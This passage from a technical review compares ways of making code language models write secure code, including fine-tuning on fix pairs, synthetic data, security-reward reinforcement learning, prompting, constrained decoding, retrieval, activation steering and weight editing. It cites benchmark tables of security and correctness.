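Li and colleagues trained on the pairs with SafeCoder's two losses, mixing in ordinary programming tasks. For the secure programs, they used standard instruction tuning. They measured security with CodeQL on CWEBench, their own set of 93 scenarios, and measured correctness and security together on CWEval.

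| Model and training | CWEBench security rate | CWEval secure-pass@1 | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, pretrained | 47.6% | 8.9% | 25.5% |
| SafeCoder | 60.6% | 7.1% | 32.0% |
| 856 pairs | 64.4% | 22.9% | 34.7% |
| 15,600 secure programs | 69.8% | 22.9% | 35.6% |
| Mistral-7B, pretrained | 51.5% | 12.5% | 23.0% |
| SafeCoder | 60.4% | 11.5% | 31.3% |
| 856 pairs | 61.3% | 17.9% | 31.6% |
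| 15,600 secure programs | 66.4% | 18.3% | 25.9% |
| CodeGen2-7B, pretrained | 48.8% | 7.4% | 15.3% |
| 856 pairs | 49.0% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| 15,600 secure programs | 57.0% | 7.5% | 16.3% |
| StarCoder-1B, pretrained | 55.4% | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| 856 pairs | 63.4% | 7.4% | 6.7% |
| 15,600 secure programs | 67.5% | 7.4% | 10.9% |

The CWEval scores for CodeLlama and Mistral are the best evidence for synthetic data in these four studies, because they don't depend on a static analyser. The margin over SafeCoder is 16 points for CodeLlama and 7 for Mistral. The paper reports a 157% gain for CodeLlama over its pretrained version, but this is a gain of 14 points from an unusually low starting score. Peng and colleagues measured 13.8% for the pretrained CodeLlama-7B on the same benchmark, which would reduce the gain to about 9 points.

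The other two models' CWEval scores changed by at most 1.3 points. Training on the pairs also cut their HumanEval scores by more than 40%, even though the mixture included ordinary programming tasks.

SafeCoder was at a disadvantage on CWEBench. The benchmark covers 44 classes, apparently the same ones Secure-Instruct's data was written for, while SafeCoder was trained on 25. The ordinary programming tasks used in training also differed, because Li and colleagues used the SafeCoder models as released instead of retraining them with Secure-Instruct's tasks.

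### Repairing 37,540 C programs by rule

In *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) at Sungkyunkwan University generated far more data without using a language model. They searched CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems, and found 37,540 C programs that CodeQL flagged. They then applied hand-written rules that inserted missing checks, replaced unsafe functions and released unused memory. This reduced CodeQL's warnings from 129,441 to 6,122 and left 33,975 programs with no warnings.

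The dataset is large but narrow. Unchecked return values and memory leaks made up about 80% of the original warnings, and nothing in it covers web programs or databases.

Chae and colleagues trained four models only on the repaired programs. They used prefix tuning and prompt tuning, a simpler method that adds trained vectors only at the model's input. Each model wrote programs for 68 prompts. The table shows how many programs compiled and how many of those passed CodeQL's checks.

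| Model | Untuned | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-16B | 22 of 39 | 25 of 39 | 21 of 36 |
| CodeGen-6B | 10 of 21 | 27 of 38 | 18 of 35 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 19 of 35 | 26 of 30 | 43 of 54 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 20 of 32 | 36 of 52 | 36 of 51 |

Much of the improvement came from more programs compiling. With StarCoder2-3B, the number of secure programs rose from 20 to 36, but the share of compiling programs that were secure rose only from 63% to about 70%. Training on any set of working C programs might have produced part of this gain. The researchers did not make that comparison or test whether the programs did their task.

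### Where the extra security came from

These datasets differ from SafeCoder's in size, coverage, loss and base model all at once, but a few experiments separate some of the factors.

Li and colleagues provide the cleanest test of how the amount of data affects security. They retrained their four models on 865 of the 15,600 secure programs, keeping all 78 combinations of class and language. The average CWEBench security rate was 50.8% before training, 59.8% with 865 programs and 65.2% with all of them. The first 865 programs raised the rate by 9 points, and using about 18 times as much data raised it by another 5. Xu and colleagues cut ProSec's data to the size of SafeCoder's and tested Phi-3-mini on a sample of the prompts. The share of vulnerable programs was 33.1% with SafeCoder's pairs, 28.9% with the reduced ProSec set and 25.0% with the full one, so about half of ProSec's advantage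 over SafeCoder came from its size.

Covering the tested vulnerability classes mattered less than the argument about rare classes would suggest. Saqib and colleagues removed from DiSCo every class that appears in SecurityEval or LLMSecEval, another collection of risky prompts. Training on the remaining data still reduced the share of StarCoder2-7B's programs flagged on SecurityEval from 56.3% to 16.6%. The full data reduced it to 11.4%, so nearly nine-tenths of the gain remained without those classes. The model may have learned general habits, or related classes that stayed in the data may have taught it the same repairs. SafeCoder's pairs, by contrast, hardly helped with unseen classes in three of four models.

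The choice of loss can matter as much as the choice of data. On the same synthetic pairs from ProSec, DPO lowered Phi-3-mini's share of vulnerable programs from 40.8% to 34.7%, while SimPO lowered it to 25.4%. SimPO with SafeCoder's collected fixes reached 33.1%, slightly better than DPO with ProSec's synthetic ones. However, Xu and colleagues tuned SimPO's settings much more thoroughly than DPO's, which probably exaggerates the difference between the losses.

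It is less clear whether a synthetic dataset needs the vulnerable half of each pair. Training on Secure-Instruct's 856 pairs gave an average security rate of 59.5%, and training on its 865 secure programs gave 59.8%. In SafeCoder's experiments, dropping the penalty on vulnerable code lowered the security rate by 5 and 12 points. But the 865 programs covered twice as many combinations of vulnerability class and programming language as the pairs, which may have made up for the missing penalty.

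The base model also affects the comparison. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) applied SafeCoder to CodeLlama-7B and the newer Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, CodeLlama's pass@1 rose from 26.0% to 34.9%, while Qwen's fell from 79.9% to 62.1%. SafeCoder's ordinary training examples, which date from 2023, were probably better than CodeLlama's original instruction data and worse than Qwen's.

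### When the same analyser selects the data and scores the test

The DiSCo study used CodeQL and Bandit to supply some of the issue descriptions, guide GPT-4o's revisions and score the trained models. ProSec appears to use the same analyser that scores CyberSecEval. Secure-Instruct used CodeQL both to help select its programs and to score CWEBench. As with SafeCoder, a model trained this way may partly learn what the analyser overlooks.

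One of Saqib and colleagues' results suggests that this happens to some extent. On SecurityEval, the analysers flagged 53.2% of GPT-4o's programs and 11.4% of StarCoder2's after LPO. GPT-4o is much better at programming and had written all of StarCoder2's DiSCo training data, but the smaller model had the advantage of training on programs that GPT-4o had revised to satisfy these same analysers.

Li and colleagues checked 291 programs that CodeQL had passed and found them all secure. In Dai and colleagues' check, CodeQL missed 19 of 21 vulnerable programs. These results are hard to reconcile unless the reviewers applied different standards.

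CWEval avoids the problem because a program fails only if it behaves insecurely under an actual attack, as *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* explains. Wu and colleagues used CWEval to test ProSec, SafeCoder and their own method, SecCoderX. They scored each secure program by the share of functional tests it passed and gave insecure programs zero.

| Model | Untuned | SafeCoder | ProSec | SecCoderX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
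| CodeLlama-7B | 19.0% | 15.6% | 13.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 30.4% | 16.4% | 11.8% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.9% | 16.0% | 25.0% | 34.3% |

ProSec lowered the joint score in all three models and did worse than SafeCoder in two. With ProSec, CodeLlama's pass@1 on HumanEval+ stayed at 26.0%, but the share of CWEval's functional tests it passed fell from 42.5% to 27.4%. Xu and colleagues had relied on general programming tests to show that ProSec did no harm, and such tests would not have revealed this loss. The result for the larger Qwen model is less fair to ProSec because Wu and colleagues had to use pairs made from CodeLlama's mistakes.

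*Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that DiSCo lowered secure-pass@1 on CWEval's C and C++ tasks, by 4 to 6 points in three models. DiSCo contains only Python, so this is little evidence of how well it works for Python. SafeCoder's data lowered the scores too, in both C/C++ and Python.

Quan and colleagues combined the two approaches by taking 3,289 real vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues' C and C++ dataset, and having DeepSeek-R1 write and revise the repairs. They screened the repairs with CodeQL and manual spot checks. Fine-tuning on the resulting tasks raised secure-pass@1 in C and C++ by 4 to 13 points. Secure-Instruct's result for CodeLlama falls in a similar range. Synthetic repairs can therefore improve the joint score, although in both cases the method's creators ran the test.

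### Reinforcement learning with security rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new programs throughout training, a scorer scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring programs more likely. This method needs requests and a scorer, but no fix pairs. A reward for security alone would favour empty programs, so the scorer must also reward correctness.

SecCoderX uses real vulnerabilities in two ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro turned vulnerable functions into 24,000 coding requests, and an 8-billion-parameter model learned from labelled vulnerabilities to judge whether a program is secure. Wu and colleagues had no tests for that many requests. They instead rewarded programs that resemble the original model's answer:

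reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is 1 if the answer is laid out correctly, and security is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 otherwise. Length is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original answer, and falls to −2 for larger differences. Similarity compares the structure of the two programs on a scale from 0 to 1. A secure program of normal length with a similarity of 0.8 scores 7.6, an insecure one of normal length scores 2, and an empty one that the judge calls secure scores −3.

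This discourages deletion, but a program that keeps the original's mistakes earns as much as one that works. The judge is also unreliable, since about 40% of its warnings in detection tests were false. On CWEval, SecCoderX gained 3.9 and 1.4 points with the Qwen models and lost 0.9 with CodeLlama. Each model wrote one program per task, so a gain of 1.4 points is fewer than two tasks.

Quan and colleagues' method, SRCode, applies reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. It faces the same dilution problem as preference optimisation, because a single reward for a whole program gives every token the same credit. SRCode uses a much larger model to mark the tokens that make a program secure, and gives those tokens an extra reward. If the program is vulnerable, SRCode spreads a penalty evenly over all the program's tokens, because a missing check leaves no specific token to penalise.

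With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, secure-pass@1 on the 52 C and C++ tasks was 28.9% before training, 32.7% after fine-tuning and 38.5% after reinforcement learning with token rewards. Reinforcement learning with only whole-program rewards gave 30.8%, slightly worse than fine-tuning alone. The difference between the two kinds of reward is four tasks, so it needs a larger test. In one task, the function must return −1 when an array index is invalid. Code from a model trained with whole-program rewards ended the program instead, while code from SRCode's model returned −1. Scores on two general programming benchmarks stayed the same or rose slightly.

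Rewards based on unit tests measure correctness more directly, but they are hard to learn from if the model rarely passes any tests. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) therefore gives partial credit for programs that parse, run and print something, and adds a security reward. In a small pilot, the share of programs with valid syntax rose from 45% to 60%, but at least one test passed for only 5% of the prompts. Bandit found no flaws in any of the programs, so the pilot could not show whether the security reward helped.

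*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* describes a stronger design, with 655 training tasks and 164 held-out ones. One reward is the share of unit tests a program passes. A program also earns a second reward unless an attack input succeeds against it. A model wrote these inputs after reading the untrained model's solutions. Programs for the held-out tasks are scored with separate functional and security tests that are not used in the rewards. Because the attack inputs stay fixed during training, they could miss new kinds of flaws the model starts to introduce, but the held-out tests might catch them.

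## Comparisons with other ways of making a model's code more secure

Besides using SVEN or SafeCoder, developers can leave the model's weights unchanged and alter the prompt, how tokens are selected, or the checks on the finished program. They can also use security examples in a different way. Few experiments compare these options on joint scores for security and correctness. In most that do, at least one alternative beats SVEN or SafeCoder, though the winner is often the researchers' own method.

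### Asking for secure code in the prompt

The simplest alternative is to add a sentence to the prompt asking for secure code. In He and colleagues' 2024 tests, this added less than five points to any model's security rate. Huang and colleagues tried an instruction with five newer open-weight models on 17 CodeGuard+ scenarios from SVEN's nine training classes. It raised Seed-Coder-8B's joint score from 61.8% to 74.5% but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's from 69.6% to 62.3%. The average over the five models was 63.8% with no security measure, 66.0% with the instruction and 67.0% with SVEN. Each scenario accounts for almost six points of a model's score, so SVEN's one-point advantage over the instruction is negligible.

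Security instructions can backfire with models that only continue code. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* tested putting a comment emphasising security at the top of each file. StarCoder2-7B's security rate rose from 61.3% to 81.7%, but its joint score on CodeGuard+ fell from 45.5% to 13.7%. Models given such comments often wrote only more comments.

On CWEval, the same kind of comment lowered the joint score of two models by 5 to 6 points and barely changed it in two others, but the chance that at least one of ten programs was both correct and secure rose in all four. In CodeLlama-7B, for example, it rose from 38.9% to 51.0%. The comment seems to make many attempts fail while leading the model to write a few secure solutions that it would otherwise rarely write. This helps only someone who can test the attempts for both correctness and security and choose among them.

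Stronger assistants may respond better to security-focused prompts. Al Mamun and Uddin gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, such a prompt and ran it on CWEval. Its joint score works out to about 87%, compared with 81.2% for the same underlying model given only the task. The agent software may account for some of the difference.

### Constrained decoding

In constrained decoding, a person specifies text that the program must or must not contain, and the software enforces this as it picks tokens. Fu and colleagues wrote constraints for the CodeGuard+ prompts. Each is a keyword or a template, such as an array bounds check with the variable's name filled in. For a prompt about adding a large number to a user's value, the program must contain `INT_MAX`, the largest value a C `int` can hold, which programmers use to check for overflow.

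One of the two methods builds on beam sampling, so the search can satisfy the constraints without being locked early into a vulnerable solution. The other starts with a complete sequence of tokens and repeatedly revises all of them.

CodeGen-2.7B had a joint score of 51.25% with constrained decoding. With ordinary beam sampling, it scored 33.8% untuned and 36.3% with SVEN. Constrained beam sampling also raised the joint scores of all six open-weight models in the study, the largest of which had 34 billion parameters.

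The comparison is unequal because whoever writes the constraints knows the prompt and the flaw it is likely to cause, while SVEN gets no such help. Requiring `INT_MAX`, for example, comes close to giving away part of the answer. Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation for writing constraints, but a developer would still have to write them for each new task or find a way to choose them automatically.

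Later results suggest that the benefit depends on the task. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* reports that constrained decoding raised the joint scores of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by more than 9 points on CodeGuard+, for which the constraints were designed, but by only about 2 on CWEval. The paper also reports that the software returns no code when it cannot satisfy the constraints.

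### Retrieval and self-evaluation

A retrieval system searches a collection for security information relevant to the task and adds it to the prompt. Al Mamun and Uddin compared several systems on CWEval using four open-weight models. The simplest system added a general security instruction and the five CWE descriptions closest in meaning to the task. It raised the average joint score from 51.7% to 61.9% but lowered the share of programs that worked from 73.0% to 69.5%.

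Another system, CodeGuarder, uses fixes without any training, by retrieving explanations of real vulnerabilities along with the vulnerable and patched code. It brought no gain. Its average joint score was 51.9%, because only 60.1% of programs worked, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 it lowered the joint score from 81.2% to 69.6%. Descriptions of weaknesses therefore helped more than examples of fixes, although CodeGuarder also used a different collection and search method.

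Even correct examples in the prompt can make a model overcautious. BootstrapFewShot adds some of the model's own earlier solutions that passed both the security and correctness tests. When GPT-OSS-20B was given these examples and a new task, listing the contents of any valid directory, all five of its attempts were secure but only one worked. One attempt rejected every absolute path, and others allowed only the current folder.

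Al Mamun and Uddin's own system, SecGent, adds self-evaluation:

1. A model drafts an insecure solution to the task and explains the flaw.
2. The software uses the task and the draft to find 20 likely entries among 944 CWE descriptions. A model ranks them three times in different orders, and the software keeps the best five.
3. The code model writes one functional test and one security test before it has seen any solution.
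4. It then writes the program with the five descriptions in its prompt.
5. If a test fails, it gets up to two attempts at a repair. The software accepts a repair only if it passes a test that failed before and breaks nothing that passed.

The insecure draft matters because a task description rarely mentions the weakness. For example, a request for a function that stores web headers doesn't mention line breaks. Using the draft and the ranking, SecGent placed 89.1% of the relevant CWE entries in its top five, compared with 47.1% for a search using only the task.

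SecGent raised the average joint score to 71.6% and the share of programs that worked to 79.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the joint score rose from 81.2% to 92.1%. The four-model average improved by 15.5% relative to the simple retrieval system. The repairs added at most 6.7% for any model, so more than half of that improvement probably came from better-chosen descriptions and from instructions to preserve the required behaviour. SecGent uses up to nine model calls for one program.

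These gains are larger than most gains from SVEN or SafeCoder on joint tests, and SecGent also works with commercial models whose weights are not public. But Al Mamun and Uddin did not run SVEN or SafeCoder, so there is no direct comparison.

### Steering with 50 synthetic pairs (SCS-Code)

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called an activation. SCS-Code, the method in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, finds a direction in these activations that corresponds to security:

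v = average activation for secure answers − average activation for insecure answers

While the model writes code, the software adds this vector to the activation a at one chosen layer:

a ← a + αv

The number α sets how strongly v is added, and the model's weights don't change. To obtain v, the researchers showed the model a secure and an insecure version of the same program, labelled A and B in random order, and recorded the activation for each answer. They then chose the layer where adding v changed the model's answer most often. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened in layers 13 to 15 of 32.

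The vector v was computed from 50 pairs of synthetic Python programs, and adding more pairs hardly changed it. This fits He and Vechev's argument that a small dataset can be enough when the model has already learned the secure pattern. Activations often pointed away from v while the model was writing insecure code, so in those cases it represented the flaw internally but still produced it.

On the 91 CodeGuard+ prompts, steering with α = 1 raised the joint score of all six models tested by 0.9 to 7.5 points, with an average gain of 4. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite gained the most, rising from 52.8% to 60.3%. SCS-Code has no specific safeguard for correctness, but the share of working programs rose for four models and fell by at most 2.4 points for the other two.

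On CWEval, SCS-Code gained between 1 and 3 points in four models. The smallest gains may be noise, because steering in the opposite direction, which should lower the joint score, raised it by almost a point for Llama-3.1 and CodeLlama.

The same experiments re-tested the SafeCoder team's released models. On CodeGuard+, CodeLlama-7B scored 25.5% with SafeCoder, 42.1% untuned and 48.2% with SCS-Code. Mistral-7B scored 49.0% with SafeCoder, 44.2% untuned and 48.7% with SCS-Code. The paper's comparison table lists 42.2% for Mistral with SCS-Code, but that row repeats the figures for CodeLlama without it. On CWEval, SafeCoder scored below the untuned model for both CodeLlama and Mistral.

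A method that used 50 synthetic pairs and no training did better than training on SafeCoder's full dataset for CodeLlama, and about equally well for Mistral. SafeCoder may have been at a disadvantage because its models learned to answer requests, while the researchers asked every model to continue a piece of code.

### A bias on individual tokens (DeepGuard)

In DeepGuard, Huang and colleagues use SVEN's 803 pairs to fine-tune the model with LoRA and to train a small network beside it that scores code for security. The network reads the top four layers, not just the last, because they had found that signs of a vulnerability were strongest in layers before the last in four of their five models. Training raises the network's score for the fixed version of the code above its score for the vulnerable one. To protect correctness, training also includes ordinary language modelling on the fixed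 code and a KL loss against the original model.

Second, DeepGuard keeps a value T for every token in the vocabulary. During training, T rises when the token appears in a fixed program and falls when it appears in a vulnerable one. Before the model writes anything, the small network gives the prompt a security score s between 0 and 1. The software then adds a fixed bias to each token's logit, the raw score from which the model computes a probability:

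bias = (1 − s) · T / (largest absolute value of T)

If s is 0.4 and a token's scaled value is −0.8, the token's logit drops by 0.48, which lowers its odds against a neutral token by about 38%. In one command injection scenario, this adjustment made `subprocess` more likely and made the letter `f`, which starts a Python string with variables inserted, less likely.

The joint score rose in all five models, by 1.6 to 19 points. It averaged 74.8%, compared with 63.8% for the untuned models and 67.0% for SVEN. But when the researchers switched off the token bias in Seed-Coder-8B, its joint score fell from 80.7% to 61.5%, about the same as the untuned model's 61.8%. In that model, fine-tuning the weights on 803 fixes produced no measurable gain without the bias.

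The bias also applies to code where security is irrelevant. Seed-Coder-8B solved 72.1% of HumanEval problems with the bias and 79.6% without it, and two other models also did better without it. A developer can switch the bias off for ordinary code, but for Seed-Coder that would also remove the security gain.

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* tested DeepGuard on 12 scenarios from four vulnerability classes outside its training data. The joint score fell for five of six models, for example from 46.7% to 29.3% for StarCoder2-7B, and all six produced fewer working programs. Huang and colleagues had reported good results on these classes, but they measured only the share of working programs that were secure.

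### Subtracting the insecure direction (SecVecCoder)

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning. SecVecCoder, the method in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, trains two LoRA copies of a model on SVEN's 803 pairs. One learns to prefer the fixed programs and the other the vulnerable ones. It then combines them:

new weights = original + (secure copy − original) − θ · (insecure copy − original)

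Suppose a weight is 1.00 in the original model, 1.02 in the secure copy and 0.97 in the insecure one. With θ = 1.5, the new weight is 1.00 + 0.02 + 1.5 × 0.03 = 1.065, which is further from the original than the secure copy's weight. After this one-time calculation, the model runs at its normal speed.

The method needs two copies of the model that differ in security and little else. With ordinary fine-tuning, 86% to 96% of the weights moved in the same direction in both copies. The two versions of each program are nearly identical, so both copies mostly learned the shared code. This may help explain why Li and colleagues gained so little from ordinary fine-tuning on 4,900 commits. SecVecCoder instead uses localized preference optimization, the masked loss from the DiSCo study, which reduced the share of weights moving in the same direction to between 13% and 52%. The loss also includes a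 term for ordinary code, which helps protect correctness.

| Model | Untuned | SVEN | SafeCoder | DeepGuard | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 69.6 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1 | 75.5 | 79.3 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 74.8 |
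| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 67.8 | 70.6 |

The table gives joint scores in percent on the 17 scenarios from the training classes. SecVecCoder gained 17 points on average and had the best score for five of the six models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's gain of 36 points equals about six scenarios changing from never to always correct and secure.

These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the formula and θ using the same 17 scenarios. That choice is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The untuned average was 61.6%, while the secure copy alone averaged 67.8%, and subtracting the insecure direction without adding the secure one gave 70.9%.

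On the 12 scenarios from other classes, which were not used to choose θ, the average joint score rose from 51.6% to 70.7%. Nearly all of this gain came from correctness, as the share of working programs rose by 20 points while the share of those programs that were secure rose by only about 2. Correctness may have risen because SecVecCoder's training examples used almost the same instruction format as the test, which may have been unfamiliar to the untuned models. The study has no general programming test such as HumanEval, so whether the models got worse at ordinary code is unknown.

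### Editing the weights directly (SafeEdit)

Model editing changes a small part of a model's weights to correct particular outputs. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 710 of SVEN's pairs into edits. Each edit gives the model up to 150 tokens of the code that precedes the fix and makes the next 50 tokens of the fixed version more likely. Their preferred editor, UltraEdit, directly calculates the change to one layer, which takes under two minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

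Editing alone harmed some models. HumanEval pass@1 fell from 46.7% to 31.1% in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, although it hardly changed in four of the six models. SafeEdit therefore adds a second stage that trains the whole model on general programming requests, with a penalty for moving the edited weights:

loss = language-modelling loss + μ · ‖edited weights − their values after editing‖²

On the 91 CodeGuard+ prompts, SafeEdit raised the joint score of all eight models tested by 3 to 9 points. The average joint score rose from 44.3% to 50.3%, and the average share of working programs rose from 76.0% to 79.4%. The extra working programs would have added about 2 points if the same fraction of working programs had been secure, so the other 4 points came from better security.

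It is unclear how much of this came from the fixes, because Sun and colleagues report no joint score for a model trained only on the general requests. That training more than doubled StarCoder-3B's HumanEval score but lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's from 82.7% to 74.1%. SafeCoder also lowered that Qwen model's correctness.

The study's main comparison was with CoSec, in which a small model trained on the same fixes adjusts the large model's choice of each token. CoSec lowered the average joint score to 36.6% and made generation 1.4 to 3.2 times slower. The study did not include SVEN or SafeCoder.

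Sun and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset. With UltraEdit and Llama-3.2-3B, 50 pairs raised the security rate from 61.3% to 62.5%, and all 710 raised it to 70.8%, with no loss on HumanEval. At a higher sampling temperature, the full set gained only about one point. With DINM, a more aggressive editor, the full set raised the security rate to 70.6% but cut HumanEval pass@1 from 26.7% to 12.8%. More fixes can therefore improve security, but in this experiment they also required more changes to the weights, and some methods cannot make that many changes without making the model less correct.

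### Which scores can be compared

Rows with the same letter in this table come from one study and use the same models and tests. Scores from rows with different letters are not comparable.

| Group | Study and models | Method | What it needs | Correct | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fu and colleagues, CodeGen-2.7B | untuned | – | 61.4% | 33.8% |
| A | | SVEN | 803 fix pairs | 55.2% | 36.3% |
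| A | | constrained decoding | hand-written constraints | – | 51.3% |
| B | *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, CodeLlama-7B | untuned | – | 68.1% | 42.1% |
| B | | SafeCoder | fix pairs, general tasks | 35.0% | 25.5% |
| B | | SCS-Code | 50 synthetic pairs | 65.7% | 48.2% |
| C | Huang and colleagues, average of five models | untuned | – | 86.0% | 63.8% |
| C | | security instruction | – | 84.2% | 66.0% |
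| C | | constrained decoding | hand-written constraints | 83.6% | 71.5% |
| C | | SVEN | 803 fix pairs | 83.1% | 67.0% |
| C | | SafeCoder | fix pairs, general tasks | 71.9% | 61.0% |
| C | | DeepGuard | 803 fix pairs | 85.2% | 74.8% |
| D | *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, average of six models | untuned | – | 86.4% | 61.6% |
| D | | SVEN | 803 fix pairs | 80.9% | 66.1% |
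| D | | SafeCoder | fix pairs, general tasks | 82.0% | 72.4% |
| D | | DeepGuard | 803 fix pairs | 78.4% | 69.9% |
| D | | SecVecCoder | 803 fix pairs | 88.6% | 78.9% |
| E | Sun and colleagues, average of eight models | untuned | – | 76.0% | 44.3% |
| E | | SafeEdit | 710 fix pairs, general tasks | 79.4% | 50.3% |
| F | Al Mamun and Uddin, average of four models | untuned | – | 73.0% | 51.7% |
| F | | simple retrieval | CWE descriptions | 69.5% | 61.9% |
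| F | | CodeGuarder | real flaws and their fixes | 60.1% | 51.9% |
| F | | SecGent | CWE descriptions, test runs | 79.6% | 71.6% |

Groups C and D share four models and use the same 17 scenarios. For those models, the two groups' scores often differ widely for SVEN and SafeCoder, but by at most about 3 points for the untuned models and by less than 2 for DeepGuard. Gains over the untuned model are therefore more reliable than leads over SVEN or SafeCoder.

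By that standard, a small set of fixes can clearly raise the joint score of some models. The best evidence comes from the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. DeepGuard raised both models' scores by 11 to 14 points in two independent studies, and SecVecCoder raised them by 24 and 36 points. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B also gained 12 points or more from each method, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version gained only 2 or 3 points.

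These gains come from short tasks in the vulnerability classes that the fixes cover, with security measured by CodeQL. Sun and colleagues read 40 programs from similar scenarios, and their assessments matched CodeQL's results on 37, so CodeQL may be fairly accurate when checking for one expected flaw. But none of the studies tested DeepGuard, SecVecCoder or SafeEdit on CWEval, where a program has to withstand an actual attack.
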